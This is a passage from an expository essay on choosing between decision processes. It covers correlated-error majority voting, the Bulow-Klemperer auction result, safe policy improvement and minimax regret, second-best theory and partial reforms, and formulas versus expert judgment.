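where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Among openly available models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of voters who are each right 60% of the time would reach only about 63% together, and the 65% expert would beat them all.

In practice, some majority votes are more accurate than their best member and others are less accurate. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers, with accuracies of 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%, to sort speakers at council meetings. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, one point more than the best classifier. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right 94.3% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while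 the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When several models missed a question, on average 87% of them picked the same wrong answer. Giving weaker models an equal vote may also have lowered the majority's accuracy.

Li and Hai's data also show how much a designer can gain from a false model of voting. A committee can require more than a simple majority for approval when wrongful approvals do more harm, and fewer votes when wrongful refusals do more harm. Li and Hai chose these thresholds on half of the cases and tested them on the rest. Simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Thresholds calculated on the false assumption of independent errors reduced this to 52.50, and thresholds that allowed for correlation reduced it to 50.77. Designers who wrongly assumed independence would therefore still get about 82% of the improvement available from allowing for correlation.

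### One more bidder

When bidders' values for a single object come independently from the same distribution and meet some further conditions, the best way to sell it is an ordinary rising auction with a reserve price, below which the seller keeps the object. She has to know the distribution to set the reserve. Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, proved that she can earn at least as much without this knowledge by holding an auction with no reserve and one more bidder.

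Suppose values run evenly from 0 to 1 and the object is worth nothing to the seller. In a plain auction the price rises until only one bidder remains, so the seller receives the second-highest value. With three bidders, this averages 1/2. With two bidders, the best reserve price is also 1/2. A quarter of the time both bidders value the object above the reserve, and the lower of their values then averages 2/3. Half of the time only one does, and he pays 1/2. In the remaining quarter there is no sale. Expected revenue is

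1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12.

A plain auction with two bidders would have earned 1/3. The optimal reserve therefore adds 1/12, and the third bidder adds twice as much. With all three bidders, the optimal auction would earn about 0.53, compared with 1/2 for the plain auction, so the plain auction is still not optimal.

*Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) outlines a short proof. The seller could run the optimal auction for the first two bidders and, if the object does not sell, give it to the third for free. She would earn exactly what the optimal two-bidder auction earns, and the object would always go to someone. Among all procedures in which the object always goes to someone, none earns more from three similar bidders than the plain auction. The plain auction with three bidders must therefore earn at least as much as the optimal auction with two.

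The last step relies on the result from auction theory that a seller's expected revenue equals the winner's average "marginal revenue", which in this example is 2v − 1 for a bidder with value v. The plain auction always sells to the bidder with the highest v, who also has the highest marginal revenue. The proof does not require calculating the best reserve price.

Bulow and Klemperer concluded that sellers should usually put their effort into attracting bidders rather than computing the best mechanism. They applied this to the sale of the film company Paramount in 1993. Its board had agreed to sell to Viacom on terms that discouraged other bids, including a $100 million fee payable to Viacom if anyone else bought the company. The board claimed to have negotiated a better price this way. QVC, a rival bidder, sued and won, and the theorem supports the court's ruling.

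The extra bidder must be serious, meaning he values the object at least as much as the seller does. In the example, a third bidder with a 50% chance of being serious is worth exactly as much as the reserve price, and one with a smaller chance is worth less. Marginal revenue must also rise with value, and the bidders must be alike. *Semiparametric Quantile Models for Ascending Auctions with Asymmetric Bidders* (2019) studied timber auctions, where mills compete with weaker bidders called loggers. It estimated that with few bidders, the seller would gain more from an optimal reserve price than from one more logger. With four or more bidders, an extra bidder of either kind was nearly always worth more.

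An auction of many goods may need more than one extra bidder. *The Competition Complexity of Auctions* (2016) proved that n + 2m − 2 extra bidders are enough when n bidders compete for m goods, or 19 for one original bidder and ten goods. Later results require far fewer. *A Bulow-Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* (2026) shows that one extra bidder is enough when there is one original bidder and the seller bundles all the goods.

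### Guarantees as a share of the optimum

Hartline and Roughgarden (2009), in *Simple versus Optimal Mechanisms*, extended the comparison to settings where bidders differ and a seller can serve several at once, with limits on who can be served together. The optimal auction there depends on the exact distribution of every bidder's values. A simpler auction sets a reserve price for each bidder, discards bids below it, and then picks the permitted group of winners with the highest total value. It earns at least 50% of the optimal revenue. An auction that uses no reserve prices but adds a duplicate of every bidder earns at least 33% of what the optimal auction earns without the duplicates. Both guarantees require that very high values are not too common, and no fixed percentage holds without some such condition.

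*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline 2026) shows that with one object and n similar bidders, the plain auction earns at least 1 − 1/n of the optimal revenue, which is half with two bidders and 90% with ten. The proof combines two facts. Removing one of the n bidders at random costs the optimal auction at most 1/n of its revenue, and by the theorem about the extra bidder, the plain auction with n bidders earns at least as much as the optimal auction with n − 1.

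These figures are lower limits. In the uniform example with two bidders, the plain auction earns 80% of the optimum (1/3 out of 5/12), well above the guaranteed 50%.

A guarantee that a rule achieves some share of the optimum shows that it outperforms the incumbent only if the incumbent is known to achieve less than that share. Suppose a simple auction is sure to earn at least half of the best possible revenue. If the incumbent procedure earns 40%, the seller should switch. If it earns 60%, the guarantee leaves the question open, because the simple auction might earn anything from 50% to 100%.

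### Changing a policy where it is weak

Courts and agencies usually settle a case in several steps, and a reformer may want to change only some of them. A policy is a rule that prescribes an action in every situation. The **advantage** of an action is the value of taking it once and then returning to the existing policy, minus the value of following the existing policy throughout. The policy improvement theorem holds that if a new policy departs from the existing one only by choosing actions with a positive advantage, it does at least as well from every starting point, and better from any starting point where it can reach a situation in which the two policies differ.

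Suppose, for example, that half of a benefits office's claims arrive with full documents and half without. The office now decides undocumented claims at once, for a value of 6 each, and holds hearings on documented ones, also for a value of 6 each after costs. Deciding documented claims without a hearing would yield 8, an advantage of 2. Asking the other claimants for documents would cost 1 and lead to a hearing worth 6. This would yield 5, an advantage of 5 − 6 = −1. The office therefore drops the hearings but does not ask for documents, and its average value per claim rises from 6 to 7.

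This is not yet optimal. Now that a documented claim is worth 8, asking for documents yields 8 − 1 = 7 rather than 6. If the office recalculates its advantages and makes this change too, the average rises to 7.5, the highest possible with these options.

The theorem holds because departures from the incumbent can be added one at a time. Departing at the first step and then returning to the incumbent does no harm, by the definition of advantage. Departing at the second step too does no harm from there onwards, so it can't reduce the total, and the same argument applies to each remaining step. The new policy's gain is the sum of the advantages of the steps it takes.

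A new policy can do worse than the incumbent even if its actions have a positive average advantage across the situations the incumbent encounters. The new policy may lead to a different mix of situations, including some where its actions do badly. *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse* (2022) gives a bound for this case, equal to the average advantage minus a penalty that grows with the difference between the two policies. Small changes to the incumbent policy can therefore be easier to justify than large ones.

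The theorem also assumes that the office knows the true advantages and that claimants keep behaving as before. In practice, the office must estimate advantages from its records. If it has rarely skipped a hearing, its estimate of what happens without one rests on a few cases or on extrapolation from other kinds of claim. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how errors in such estimates can spread to the estimated values of earlier steps.

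### Switching only when the data are strong enough

One remedy is to adopt a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance exceeds the old policy's value. In 2015 Philip Thomas and his co-authors proposed methods that calculate such a bound from records of the old policy. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) explains the approach. The analyst weights each past case by how likely the new policy would have been to make the same choice, relative to the old one. If the old policy approved a certain kind of claim 10% of the time and the new one would always approve it, each recorded approval counts ten times. The analyst then subtracts an allowance for chance from the resulting estimate to get the bound.

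When the two processes have separate test cases, a simple form of the bound on the gain is

estimated gain − z × standard error,

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. In the earlier test with 100 cases for each process, the standard error was about 6.8 points. If the incumbent gets 60 right and the candidate 66, the bound is 6 − 1.645 × 6.8 ≈ −5.2 points. Someone who goes by the estimate adopts the candidate, while someone who goes by the bound keeps the incumbent. With the same success rates, the bound would become positive at about 350 cases each.

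Testing many candidates increases the number of cases needed, because the best-looking of ten may be ahead by luck. If the tester divides the 5% risk of error equally among ten candidates, z rises to about 2.58, and a 6-point lead requires about 860 cases each. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) includes this kind of correction in its bound. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, its method kept the rate of harmful switches at or below 5%.

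A cautious estimate can require a lot of data. According to *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020), getting a tight bound with Thomas's method can take about ten million recorded sequences of decisions. This is partly because the method reweights the recorded cases, and a few heavily weighted ones can dominate the estimate.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a less wasteful approach, which judges each part of the candidate separately. Where the records contain too few examples of an action, the new policy uses that action as often as the incumbent does. Elsewhere, it chooses whichever action looks best. The benefits office might have 2,000 records of ordinary claims decided without a hearing, but only four such records for claims involving a foreign pension. It could then drop hearings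 for ordinary claims and keep them for foreign-pension claims, however good those four results looked.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) gives the formal guarantee for such methods as

Pr(V(new) ≥ V(incumbent) − ζ) > 1 − δ.

Here ζ is the tolerated loss and δ is the risk of exceeding it. If ζ is 1 point and δ is 5%, the office can be 95% confident that the new policy is at most 1 point worse. A policy can therefore be "safe" in this sense and still be slightly worse.

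Institutions often have no written policy. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) considered data that people generate through their own judgment, as in crop management, and estimated the incumbent policy from those data. They proved that a guarantee still holds, and in their experiments the estimation reduced performance only a little. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) added a filter that excludes actions not provably safe. The filter improved average and worst-case results, most of all when data were scarce.

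*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the cautious rule to choosing how many answers a language model should generate before the best one is picked. The default is one, and the method moves to a larger number only if the lower bound on the gain is positive. As data accumulate, it settles on the best number in a fixed list, so the caution only delays the improvement. However, the proof covers very large samples, and the protection is weaker in small ones. None of these methods can evaluate a choice that the incumbent never made, which is a common gap in institutional records.

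### Minimax regret

A rule that requires strong evidence for switching but none for staying treats a bad outcome from switching differently from a missed gain from staying. The economist Charles Manski has long argued for **minimax regret**, a standard that weighs the two equally. A decision rule's expected regret in a given state of the world is the probability that it picks the worse option times the resulting loss. Minimax regret selects the rule whose largest expected regret, across all states considered possible, is smallest. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski argues that a rule with a small maximum regret is close to the best choice in every state, and that the method doesn't require prior probabilities for the states. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) also points out that minimax regret weighs both kinds of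 mistake equally when applied to medical treatments.

In the test with 100 cases each, if the error in the estimated gain follows a normal distribution with a standard error of 6.8 points, the minimax-regret rule is to choose whichever process did better. Its expected regret is never more than about 1.2 points, no matter which process is truly superior. Using the 95% bound instead keeps the expected loss from wrongly switching below 0.1 points. But if the candidate is truly 10 points better, a tester who uses the bound keeps the incumbent 57% of the time, for an expected loss of 5.7 points.

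The contrast is greatest when the data contain no information. Suppose the candidate could be from 10 points worse to 10 points better than the incumbent. Always staying with the incumbent risks a regret of 10, while tossing a coin has an expected regret of at most 5. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) recounts Manski's result that in such problems, any rule that switches half of the time on average is minimax optimal. It also shows that if one penalises the square of regret, the best choice is to move exactly half of the population to the candidate, which removes the randomness.

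A minimax-regret rule can also miss a gain that the incumbent would have secured. Hartline considers a seller facing one buyer who values the object at between 1 and some maximum, say 100. An incumbent who charges 1 always makes a sale, but forgoes 99 if the buyer would have paid 100. The minimax-regret seller picks her price at random from about 37 to 100, which limits her expected regret to about 37. If the buyer's value is 30, she sells nothing and does worse than the incumbent.

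Some decision theorists object to the minimax-regret rule because adding a third option can reverse its choice between the first two, even if nobody would pick the third. Manski accepts that this can happen but does not think it a good reason to reject the rule, because when the rule selects a unique option, no alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

For institutions, the more practical question is why the incumbent should have any advantage. Two countries might look at the same 200 test cases, one already using the 60% process and the other the 66% process. If both require a positive lower bound on the estimated improvement before switching, both keep what they have. The first country can defend this if a failed reform would be hard to undo, or if it owes special protection to people whom the switch would make worse off. If switching is easy and reversible,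 the first country gives up an expected gain of 6 points, on an even-handed reading of the data, only because the worse process came first.

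## Theory of partial reforms that make things worse

The benefits office in the earlier example could safely change one step of its procedure because it knew what the change was worth with the other steps left as they were. Reformers often instead describe an ideal institution, find that they can't have all of it, and adopt the parts they can get. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that this can make things worse, even if every adopted part belongs to the ideal.

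### A monopolist that pollutes

Suppose one company makes all the paint sold in a region and can sell Q units at a price of P = 10 − Q per unit. Each unit costs the company 2 to make and does 6 worth of damage to people downstream, who receive no compensation.

The last unit is worth 10 − Q to its buyer and costs society 8 in all, so the best output is the one at which 10 − Q = 8, or Q = 2. Total welfare is what the paint is worth to buyers minus its full cost:

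W = (10Q − Q²/2) − 8Q = 2Q − Q²/2.

Welfare at the best output is 2. The monopolist ignores the damage, but it also limits its output to keep the price up. Its revenue is (10 − Q)Q, so a further unit brings in 10 − 2Q, and the monopolist stops expanding when this falls to its own cost of 2 per unit. It makes 4 units, and welfare is 0.

In this market, the price is above the company's costs and the company does not pay for its pollution. Suppose the government corrects only the first fault, by letting in competitors. The price falls to 2, output rises to 8, and welfare drops to −16, which is worse for the region than having no paint at all. Welfare drops because the monopolist, by restricting output for its own profit, had also limited the pollution.

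| | No pollution tax | Tax of 6 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Output 4, welfare 0 | Output 1, welfare 1.5 |
| Competition | Output 8, welfare −16 | Output 2, welfare 2 |

A government that plans both reforms should start with the tax, which helps immediately, and then end the monopoly. In the other order, the region goes through −16 before reaching 2, and may stay at −16 if the government loses the next election.

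The usual rule for pollution taxes fails here too. Under competition, the tax should equal the damage, which is 6. But a monopolist who pays a tax of t makes (8 − t)/2 units, so a tax of 4 is enough to bring its output to 2, and a tax of 6 is too high as long as the monopoly lasts.

This does not make monopoly good in general. If each unit causes damage d, ending the monopoly without a tax changes welfare by 8 − 4d. That is a gain only if d is below 2, so deciding whether to end the monopoly requires an estimate of the damage.

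### The theorem

Economists had worked out the conditions for an efficient economy, such as prices equal to the cost of producing one more unit. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), most apparently thought it desirable to meet these conditions wherever they could, even if the rest of the economy did not. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that once something prevents one condition from holding, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". The **second best** is the best arrangement attainable given such an obstacle, and reaching it may require breaking the other conditions too.

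Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out the reasoning. Let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be the value of an arrangement described by n quantities, and let G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 express the limit on having more of everything at once. Write Fᵢ for the rate at which value rises with xᵢ, and Gᵢ for the rate at which xᵢ uses up what is available. At the optimum, every pair of quantities satisfies

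Fᵢ/Fⱼ = Gᵢ/Gⱼ.

The left side is how much of j it would be worth giving up for a little more of i, and the right side is how much of j one has to give up to get it. If they differed, trading some i for j, or some j for i, would raise the total.

Now suppose an obstacle keeps one pair out of line, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ for some k other than 1. The best arrangement that remains possible maximises

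F − βG − μ(F₁/Fₙ − k × G₁/Gₙ),

where β and μ measure how much value one could gain by relaxing each of the two constraints. Setting the rate of change to zero for each quantity gives Fᵢ = βGᵢ + μHᵢ, where Hᵢ is the effect of xᵢ on the expression in brackets. For any other pair, the condition is now

Fᵢ/Fⱼ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ)/(βGⱼ + μHⱼ).

The planner must now also count each quantity's effect on the pair that is out of line. The old condition holds again for i and j if neither affects that pair, or if their effects on it are in proportion to their costs. Economists call the condition under which this happens separability, and Wiens cites several who consider it very unlikely in an economy with thousands of products.

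An example in Wiens (2015), *Assessing Ideal Theories*, illustrates the second effect. A monopolist sells coconuts for $3 that cost $1.50 to produce, while bananas sell at their cost of $1 a pound. Suppose a small tax raises the price of bananas to $1.10, so people buy 100 pounds fewer bananas and 20 more coconuts. The bananas they gave up were worth between $1.00 and $1.10 a pound to them and cost $1.00 to grow, so the loss is about $5. The extra coconuts are worth about $3 each and cost $1.50, so the gain is about $30. Bananas should therefore sell above cost for as long as coconuts do. If people liked to eat the two together, the best policy would be a subsidy for bananas instead.

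The theorem does not imply that partial reforms usually fail. The pollution tax, a partial reform, raised welfare from 0 to 1.5. As Wiens puts the result, we cannot determine whether meeting more of the conditions is an improvement until we look at the particular case.

### Which obstacles trigger it

The proof does not involve prices or goods, so Wiens argues that the theorem applies wherever people judge options by several criteria that they must trade off, and where small changes in an option make small changes in its value. He applies it to political ideals, arguing that if a society cannot strike the ideal balance between freedom and security, it should not necessarily strike the ideal balance between freedom and equality, even if it could. His numerical example illustrates this badly because its two balance conditions reduce to the same equation, so a society that breaks one also breaks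 the other. The general argument doesn't depend on the example.

Wiens also shows that many obstacles do not trigger the theorem. Suppose a hospital can't hire more than ten surgeons. This limit doesn't directly affect the other quantities, so the hospital should still divide its remaining money between nurses and beds until the last dollar does equal good in both. A change in costs doesn't trigger the theorem either. If nurses become more expensive, the hospital applies the same rule to the new costs. The theorem does apply if insurers overpay for surgery, so that the hospital operates on patients who would do better with drugs. Extra beds may then lead to more needless operations, and the hospital should perhaps have fewer beds per nurse than it would under the ideal rule.

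*Assessing Ideal Theories* criticises philosophers for applying the theorem whenever the real world fails to match an assumption behind an ideal. The theorem applies only when one of the conditions describing the optimum itself remains unmet.

*The Epistemology of Second Best* extends the idea to knowledge and argues that knowing more need not lead to decisions that serve a goal better, even if the extra knowledge is free. Suppose a drug's true benefits are 12 units and its true harms are 8, but an official overestimates both by 10. She compares 22 with 18 and approves the drug, as she should. If someone corrects only her estimate of the benefits, she compares 12 with 18 and refuses it. On average, free information cannot harm a person who reasons correctly from everything she knows, but correcting only one of several offsetting mistakes can make a decision worse.

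### Nearest in what respect?

In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts the proof but doubts that it shows much about whether to get as close to an ideal as possible. The proof concerns the ratios between quantities that interact, and people probably don't value such quantities for their own sake. If total value is a sum, V₁(X₁) + … + Vₙ(Xₙ), in which each X is good in itself and more of it is always better, then one should make the sum as large as possible. Schwarz finds it plausible that the best attainable state is then also the nearest to the ideal in these valuable features.

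His point applies to the paint market, where nobody values the number of companies for its own sake. At the optimum, the paint is worth 18 to its buyers, costs 4 to make and causes 12 in damage. These figures are 32, 8 and 24 under monopoly, and 48, 16 and 48 under competition. Monopoly is nearer to the optimum on all three measures. Competition looks nearer only when the comparison is of industry structure.

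The reply does not help much with choosing a reform, however. If nearness is measured by total shortfall in value, the nearest state is the best one by definition, and the reformer has to estimate its value before she can know that it is near. Beforehand, she can mostly observe only structure, such as how many companies compete or whether judges stand for election, and the theorem applies to structure.

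Richard Wagner, in *Welfare economics and second-best theory*, objects to this whole way of arguing. Classical economists used models, along with judgment and practical knowledge that no model could contain, to help them think about policy. He complains that later economists made the models themselves the object of debate. In the abstract, he grants that the theory may be useful for "blackboard demonstrations" but denies that it can advance the analysis of public issues.

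This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to have computed the second-best arrangement of an actual economy. It is weaker against using the theorem to deny that removing one market failure must help, because that belief came from the same kind of model. Wagner recognises this and rejects both. A reformer who gives up such models may still have good reasons for ending a monopoly, but they will have to come from evidence about that monopoly.

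### Acting without a general rule

The law professor John Donohue, in *Some Thoughts on Law and Economics and the General Theory*, found the theorem "paralyzing" because it offers no clear replacement for what it attacks. Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, answers that he and Lancaster meant it only as a warning against using the conditions of a full optimum to guide single reforms, not as a reason for inaction. He writes that he would never have given policy advice if he had thought that one must first calculate the second-best optimum for the whole economy. For example, officials who want to reduce traffic congestion can measure how bad it is now, estimate what a road charge would do, and look for side effects such as a heavier burden on the poor.

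Lipsey disagrees with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng about officials who know too little to tell which direction would be an improvement. Suppose welfare is −x², where x is the distance between the tax and its unknown best level, and x is now 3. Moving the tax 1 closer to that level raises welfare from −9 to −4, a gain of 5, while moving it 1 further away lowers welfare to −16, a loss of 7. An official who is equally likely to move it either way loses 1 on average and should leave the tax unchanged.

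Ng uses this reasoning to recommend the rules that would hold in an ideal economy. Lipsey replies that it supports those rules only where they are already in force. If the present tax is different, the same reasoning supports keeping it rather than switching to the ideal one. He adds that the welfare curve may bend the other way far from its peak, in which case even a change made without knowing which direction is better would raise welfare on average.

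Lipsey's argument seems stronger. It also gives the status quo a small advantage, which minimax regret does not, but that advantage depends on not knowing which direction is better. In the example, an official whose evidence points the right way more than seven times in twelve should take the step. Lipsey and Ng both want to tax a factory whose smoke does harm, without first working out its connections to every other market, because they already know which direction is better.

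### Best practice among weak institutions

International advisers often recommend that poorer countries adopt "best practice", which usually means institutions that work well in rich countries. Rodrik (2008) cautions against this in *Second-best Institutions*, because an imported institution may depend on others that the country lacks, or weaken an existing arrangement that was doing the same job.

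Contract enforcement shows how this could happen. Suppose courts work badly and merchants deal only with partners they have known for years. A partnership is worth 10 a year to each merchant. A merchant could gain 30 once by cheating his partner, but he would then have to trade with strangers, which is worth only 2 a year. If he values future income at five times its yearly amount, cheating would cost him 5 × (10 − 2) = 40, so he stays honest.

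A reform then improves the courts enough to make trade with strangers worth 5 a year, but not enough to protect partners from each other. A cheater now loses only 5 × (10 − 5) = 25 and still gains 30. The partnerships collapse, and everybody trades with strangers for half of what they used to earn. A complete reform that made trade with strangers worth 12 a year would have left everybody better off. An adviser who scored the country on its courts alone would report steady progress, because the courts improved at every stage.

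These numbers prove only that the mechanism is possible. In a country where few merchants rely on such partnerships, a partial reform of the courts would do good, so an adviser needs to know how people manage without the institution before recommending it.

### Is an ideal any use?

Philosophers have debated the same problem about justice. John Rawls held that people need a theory of a perfectly just society to guide their actions in an unjust one. Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, recounts the dispute that followed. Amartya Sen replied that people can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing which is the highest in the world, as long as they can measure height. Knowing what a perfectly just society looks like would not be enough to rank the others either, because they fall short in different ways, some in liberty and others in equality, and a description of the best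 society does not settle how to weigh these shortfalls. Sen also pointed out that a person who likes red wine best may prefer white to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red.

Followers of Rawls have two main answers. John Simmons argues that the purpose of reform is to reach perfect justice eventually. A reformer who accepts every improvement may get stuck short of it, as a walker who always goes uphill may end up on a minor peak, so she needs to know what perfect justice is. Others say that an ideal consists of principles, not a design for institutions, and that reformers should choose whichever feasible institutions satisfy the principles best. Wiens's extension of the theorem challenges this second answer, because when part of the ideal balance between principles is out of reach, that balance can also stop being the right aim.

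Gerald Gaus, replying to critics in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, shows the drawback of Simmons's answer. He imagines a society that can run each of four areas of life by market, bureaucracy or democratic vote, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible arrangements. At present a bureaucracy supplies public goods, while markets handle private goods, incomes and jobs. One kind of socialist scores this society at 50. Her ideal, which scores 100, would keep the market for private goods and run the other three areas by democratic vote.

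Voting on public goods would be a step towards the ideal, but as long as markets determine incomes, the rich may control the votes, and the score might fall to 40. Having a bureaucracy set incomes instead might raise it to 60, but would give experts power and lead away from self-government. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice". It arises because the value of democracy in one area depends on how the society runs the others. He cites fieldwork by Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules of real institutions depend strongly on each other, so changing one can produce a very different result.

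A rough calculation shows how confident the socialist would have to be. Suppose that pursuing the ideal means ten years at 40, followed by twenty years at 100 if the plan works and at 40 if it doesn't. The alternative is thirty years at 60. If the plan works with probability p, pursuing the ideal is worth 1,200 + 1,200p in total and the alternative is worth 1,800, so she should pursue the ideal only if p is at least one half. Gaus doubts that anyone can be so sure about a society very different from their own. He expects people to revise their view of the ideal as they approach it.

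David Estlund compares some ideals to three pills that a doctor prescribes together. A patient who takes only two may end up worse off than one who takes none. Estlund holds that a theory can still be right about what justice requires, even if people would do harm by approximating it.

Wiens takes a position between the two sides, arguing that the theorem gives no reason against aiming for an ideal that a society can realise completely. But anyone who claims that each step towards the ideal is an improvement has to show it by studying causes and comparing alternatives, which political philosophers have usually left to others. He also points out that Gaus's picture assumes a numerical scale of justice and obscures the question of how anyone could justify it. Sen also needs some scale, at least for the options he compares.

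Sen is right that choosing between two available processes doesn't require knowing the ideal one, because measuring both against the same ideal doesn't change which is better. The ideal matters when choosing one option now would rule out a better one later. The value of that later option must then be counted like any other consequence, discounted for the chance that society would never reach it or would not like it.

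### Searching one step at a time

Gaus bases his argument on the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study how genes interact. An organism has N genes, and each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and on the states of K others. The model can also describe an institution with N features. A reformer changes one feature at a time and keeps every change that raises the total. She stops at a **local peak**, an arrangement that no single change can improve.

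If K is zero, each feature has a better setting regardless of how the others are set, so there is only one peak. Someone who keeps making improvements will reach it, and no reform toward the ideal can do harm.

At the other extreme, every feature affects every other. Ten features with two settings each give 1,024 arrangements. Each feature contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and an arrangement's value is the average of these contributions. Changing one feature changes all the contributions, so an arrangement's value is unrelated to those of its neighbours, the ten arrangements that differ from it in one feature. An arrangement is a local peak if it is better than all ten neighbours. The chance of this is one in eleven, so there are about 93 peaks on average. A random arrangement is worth 0.50 on average, an average peak about 0.64 and the highest peak nearly 0.8. Searching one change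 at a time therefore improves greatly on a random starting point but will probably stop well below the best arrangement.

The management scholar Daniel Levinthal applied the model to organisations in 1997. In his simulations, organisations with many interacting features tended to keep parts of their original design, because each one climbed a peak near its starting point. When conditions changed, loosely connected organisations could adapt gradually, while tightly connected ones depended more on risky changes to many features at once.

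Interacting features are a reason to change several things together, just as Estlund's patient should take all three pills or none. But this requires knowing which features interact. It also helps to have people who see the problem differently, because one person may see an obvious improvement to an arrangement that another cannot improve. Lu Hong and Scott Page built this idea into a mathematical model of group problem solving. Gaus cautions that a change that looks small and familiar to one person may look so remote to the others that they cannot judge it.

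### Lindblom's case for small steps

In 1959, the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended what he called "muddling through". Officials cannot list all their goals, rank them and work out the best policy, so they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. Lindblom thought this was also how they should work, because they know most about the effects of policies close to those they have tried. They can also agree on a change without agreeing on why it is good, and if it goes wrong, they can correct it before it does much damage.

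*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) draws on Lindblom's reasoning to support targeted reforms, along with Edmund Burke's view that old institutions embody unwritten knowledge. It also invokes Chesterton's fence, the maxim that one should not remove a fence before learning why somebody put it there. Following the maxim would not be enough in the case of the paint monopoly. Nobody created the monopoly to limit pollution, so learning its purpose would not reveal that it had this effect.

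If the government ran a small trial, letting in just enough competition to raise output from 4 units to 5, welfare would fall from 0 to −2.5. Someone who measured the pollution would see the harm, and the trial would do only a fraction of the damage of opening the market completely. The theorem does not undermine Lindblom's method, because he compares each step with the present policy and does not ask whether it resembles an ideal.

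Small steps are a poor test of a reform that helps only when it is nearly complete. The merchants lost half their income when the courts improved a little, and a government that judged by this result would restore the old courts and never learn that good ones were worth 12. It might not even be able to restore the earlier situation, because partners who have cheated each other do not trust each other again when a law changes. A complete reform in one province would be a better trial than a slight reform everywhere.

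### Counting the side effects

The theorem shows that a process closer to the ideal is not necessarily better. It does not undermine a direct comparison of two feasible processes, which Demsetz asked for, provided the comparison covers everything that matters. Economists routinely make such comparisons. *A Brief History of Second-Best Theory* describes a huge literature on whether one set of distorting taxes is better than another that raises the same revenue, given that other distortions remain.

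The difficulty is in the proviso. Suppose an evaluator studies how the end of the paint monopoly affects buyers and sellers. The buyers' gain from trade, which is the value of the paint to them minus what they pay, rises from 8 to 32, while profits fall from 16 to zero. Buyers and sellers together are 8 units better off, so the evaluator reports a success. But the study includes nobody who lives downstream, where the damage has risen from 24 to 48. The same thing can happen when many firms adopt one algorithm that is more accurate for each firm considered alone.

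An evaluator therefore has to look for effects outside the decisions under study, especially where the existing institution may have been limiting another problem by accident. When a process affects little beyond the case it decides, as when a doctor chooses between two diagnoses, counting right and wrong answers comes much closer to a full comparison.

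## Tests of simple formulas against experts on past records

Psychiatric diagnosis was one of the first tasks on which researchers compared formulas with experts by counting right and wrong answers. They took cases that experts had already judged, applied a formula to the same facts, and checked which predictions were closer to the actual outcomes. Such a test is cheap and puts no patient or applicant at risk, so it is often the first evidence about a proposed decision process.

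Scoring a formula on the same cases used to choose its weights is unfair to the experts. The formula will look better than it is, because its weights will fit chance features of those cases as well as real patterns. Researchers usually avoid this with **cross-validation**, which means choosing the weights on some of the cases and testing them on others.

### Clinicians and formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and they favoured the formulas. Robyn Dawes recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that about ten years later Meehl knew of only one study in which clinicians had done better, and that another psychologist, Lewis Goldberg, soon disputed it.

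Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, neither had a large lead. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl describe formulas as almost invariably equal or superior to experts. This is accurate, but many of the results were roughly equal. A tie can still favour the formula, since it usually costs less to run than a panel of clinicians.

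An expert sometimes knows a decisive fact that the formula doesn't include. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema every week and has just broken his leg. A formula based on his habits would predict that he will go this week, but anyone who knew about the leg would overrule it. However, experts also treat facts as decisive when they are not. In the pooled studies, clinicians did relatively worse against the formulas when the evidence included an interview, even though one would expect an interview to give them information missing from the file.

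### Weights that nobody optimised

Meehl's formulas mostly used the weights that fitted past cases best. Dawes asked how much of their success depended on having the best-fitting weights. He called a linear formula "improper" if its weights came from a non-optimal method, such as intuition, random choice or setting them all equal.

One of his cases was graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. The faculty rated 111 students some years after admission, and he compared these ratings with predictions that could have been made from the application files. The admissions committee's own scores had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. A formula with fitted weights for test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college reached 0.38 in cross-validation. Putting the three measures on a common scale and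 weighting them equally gave a correlation of 0.48.

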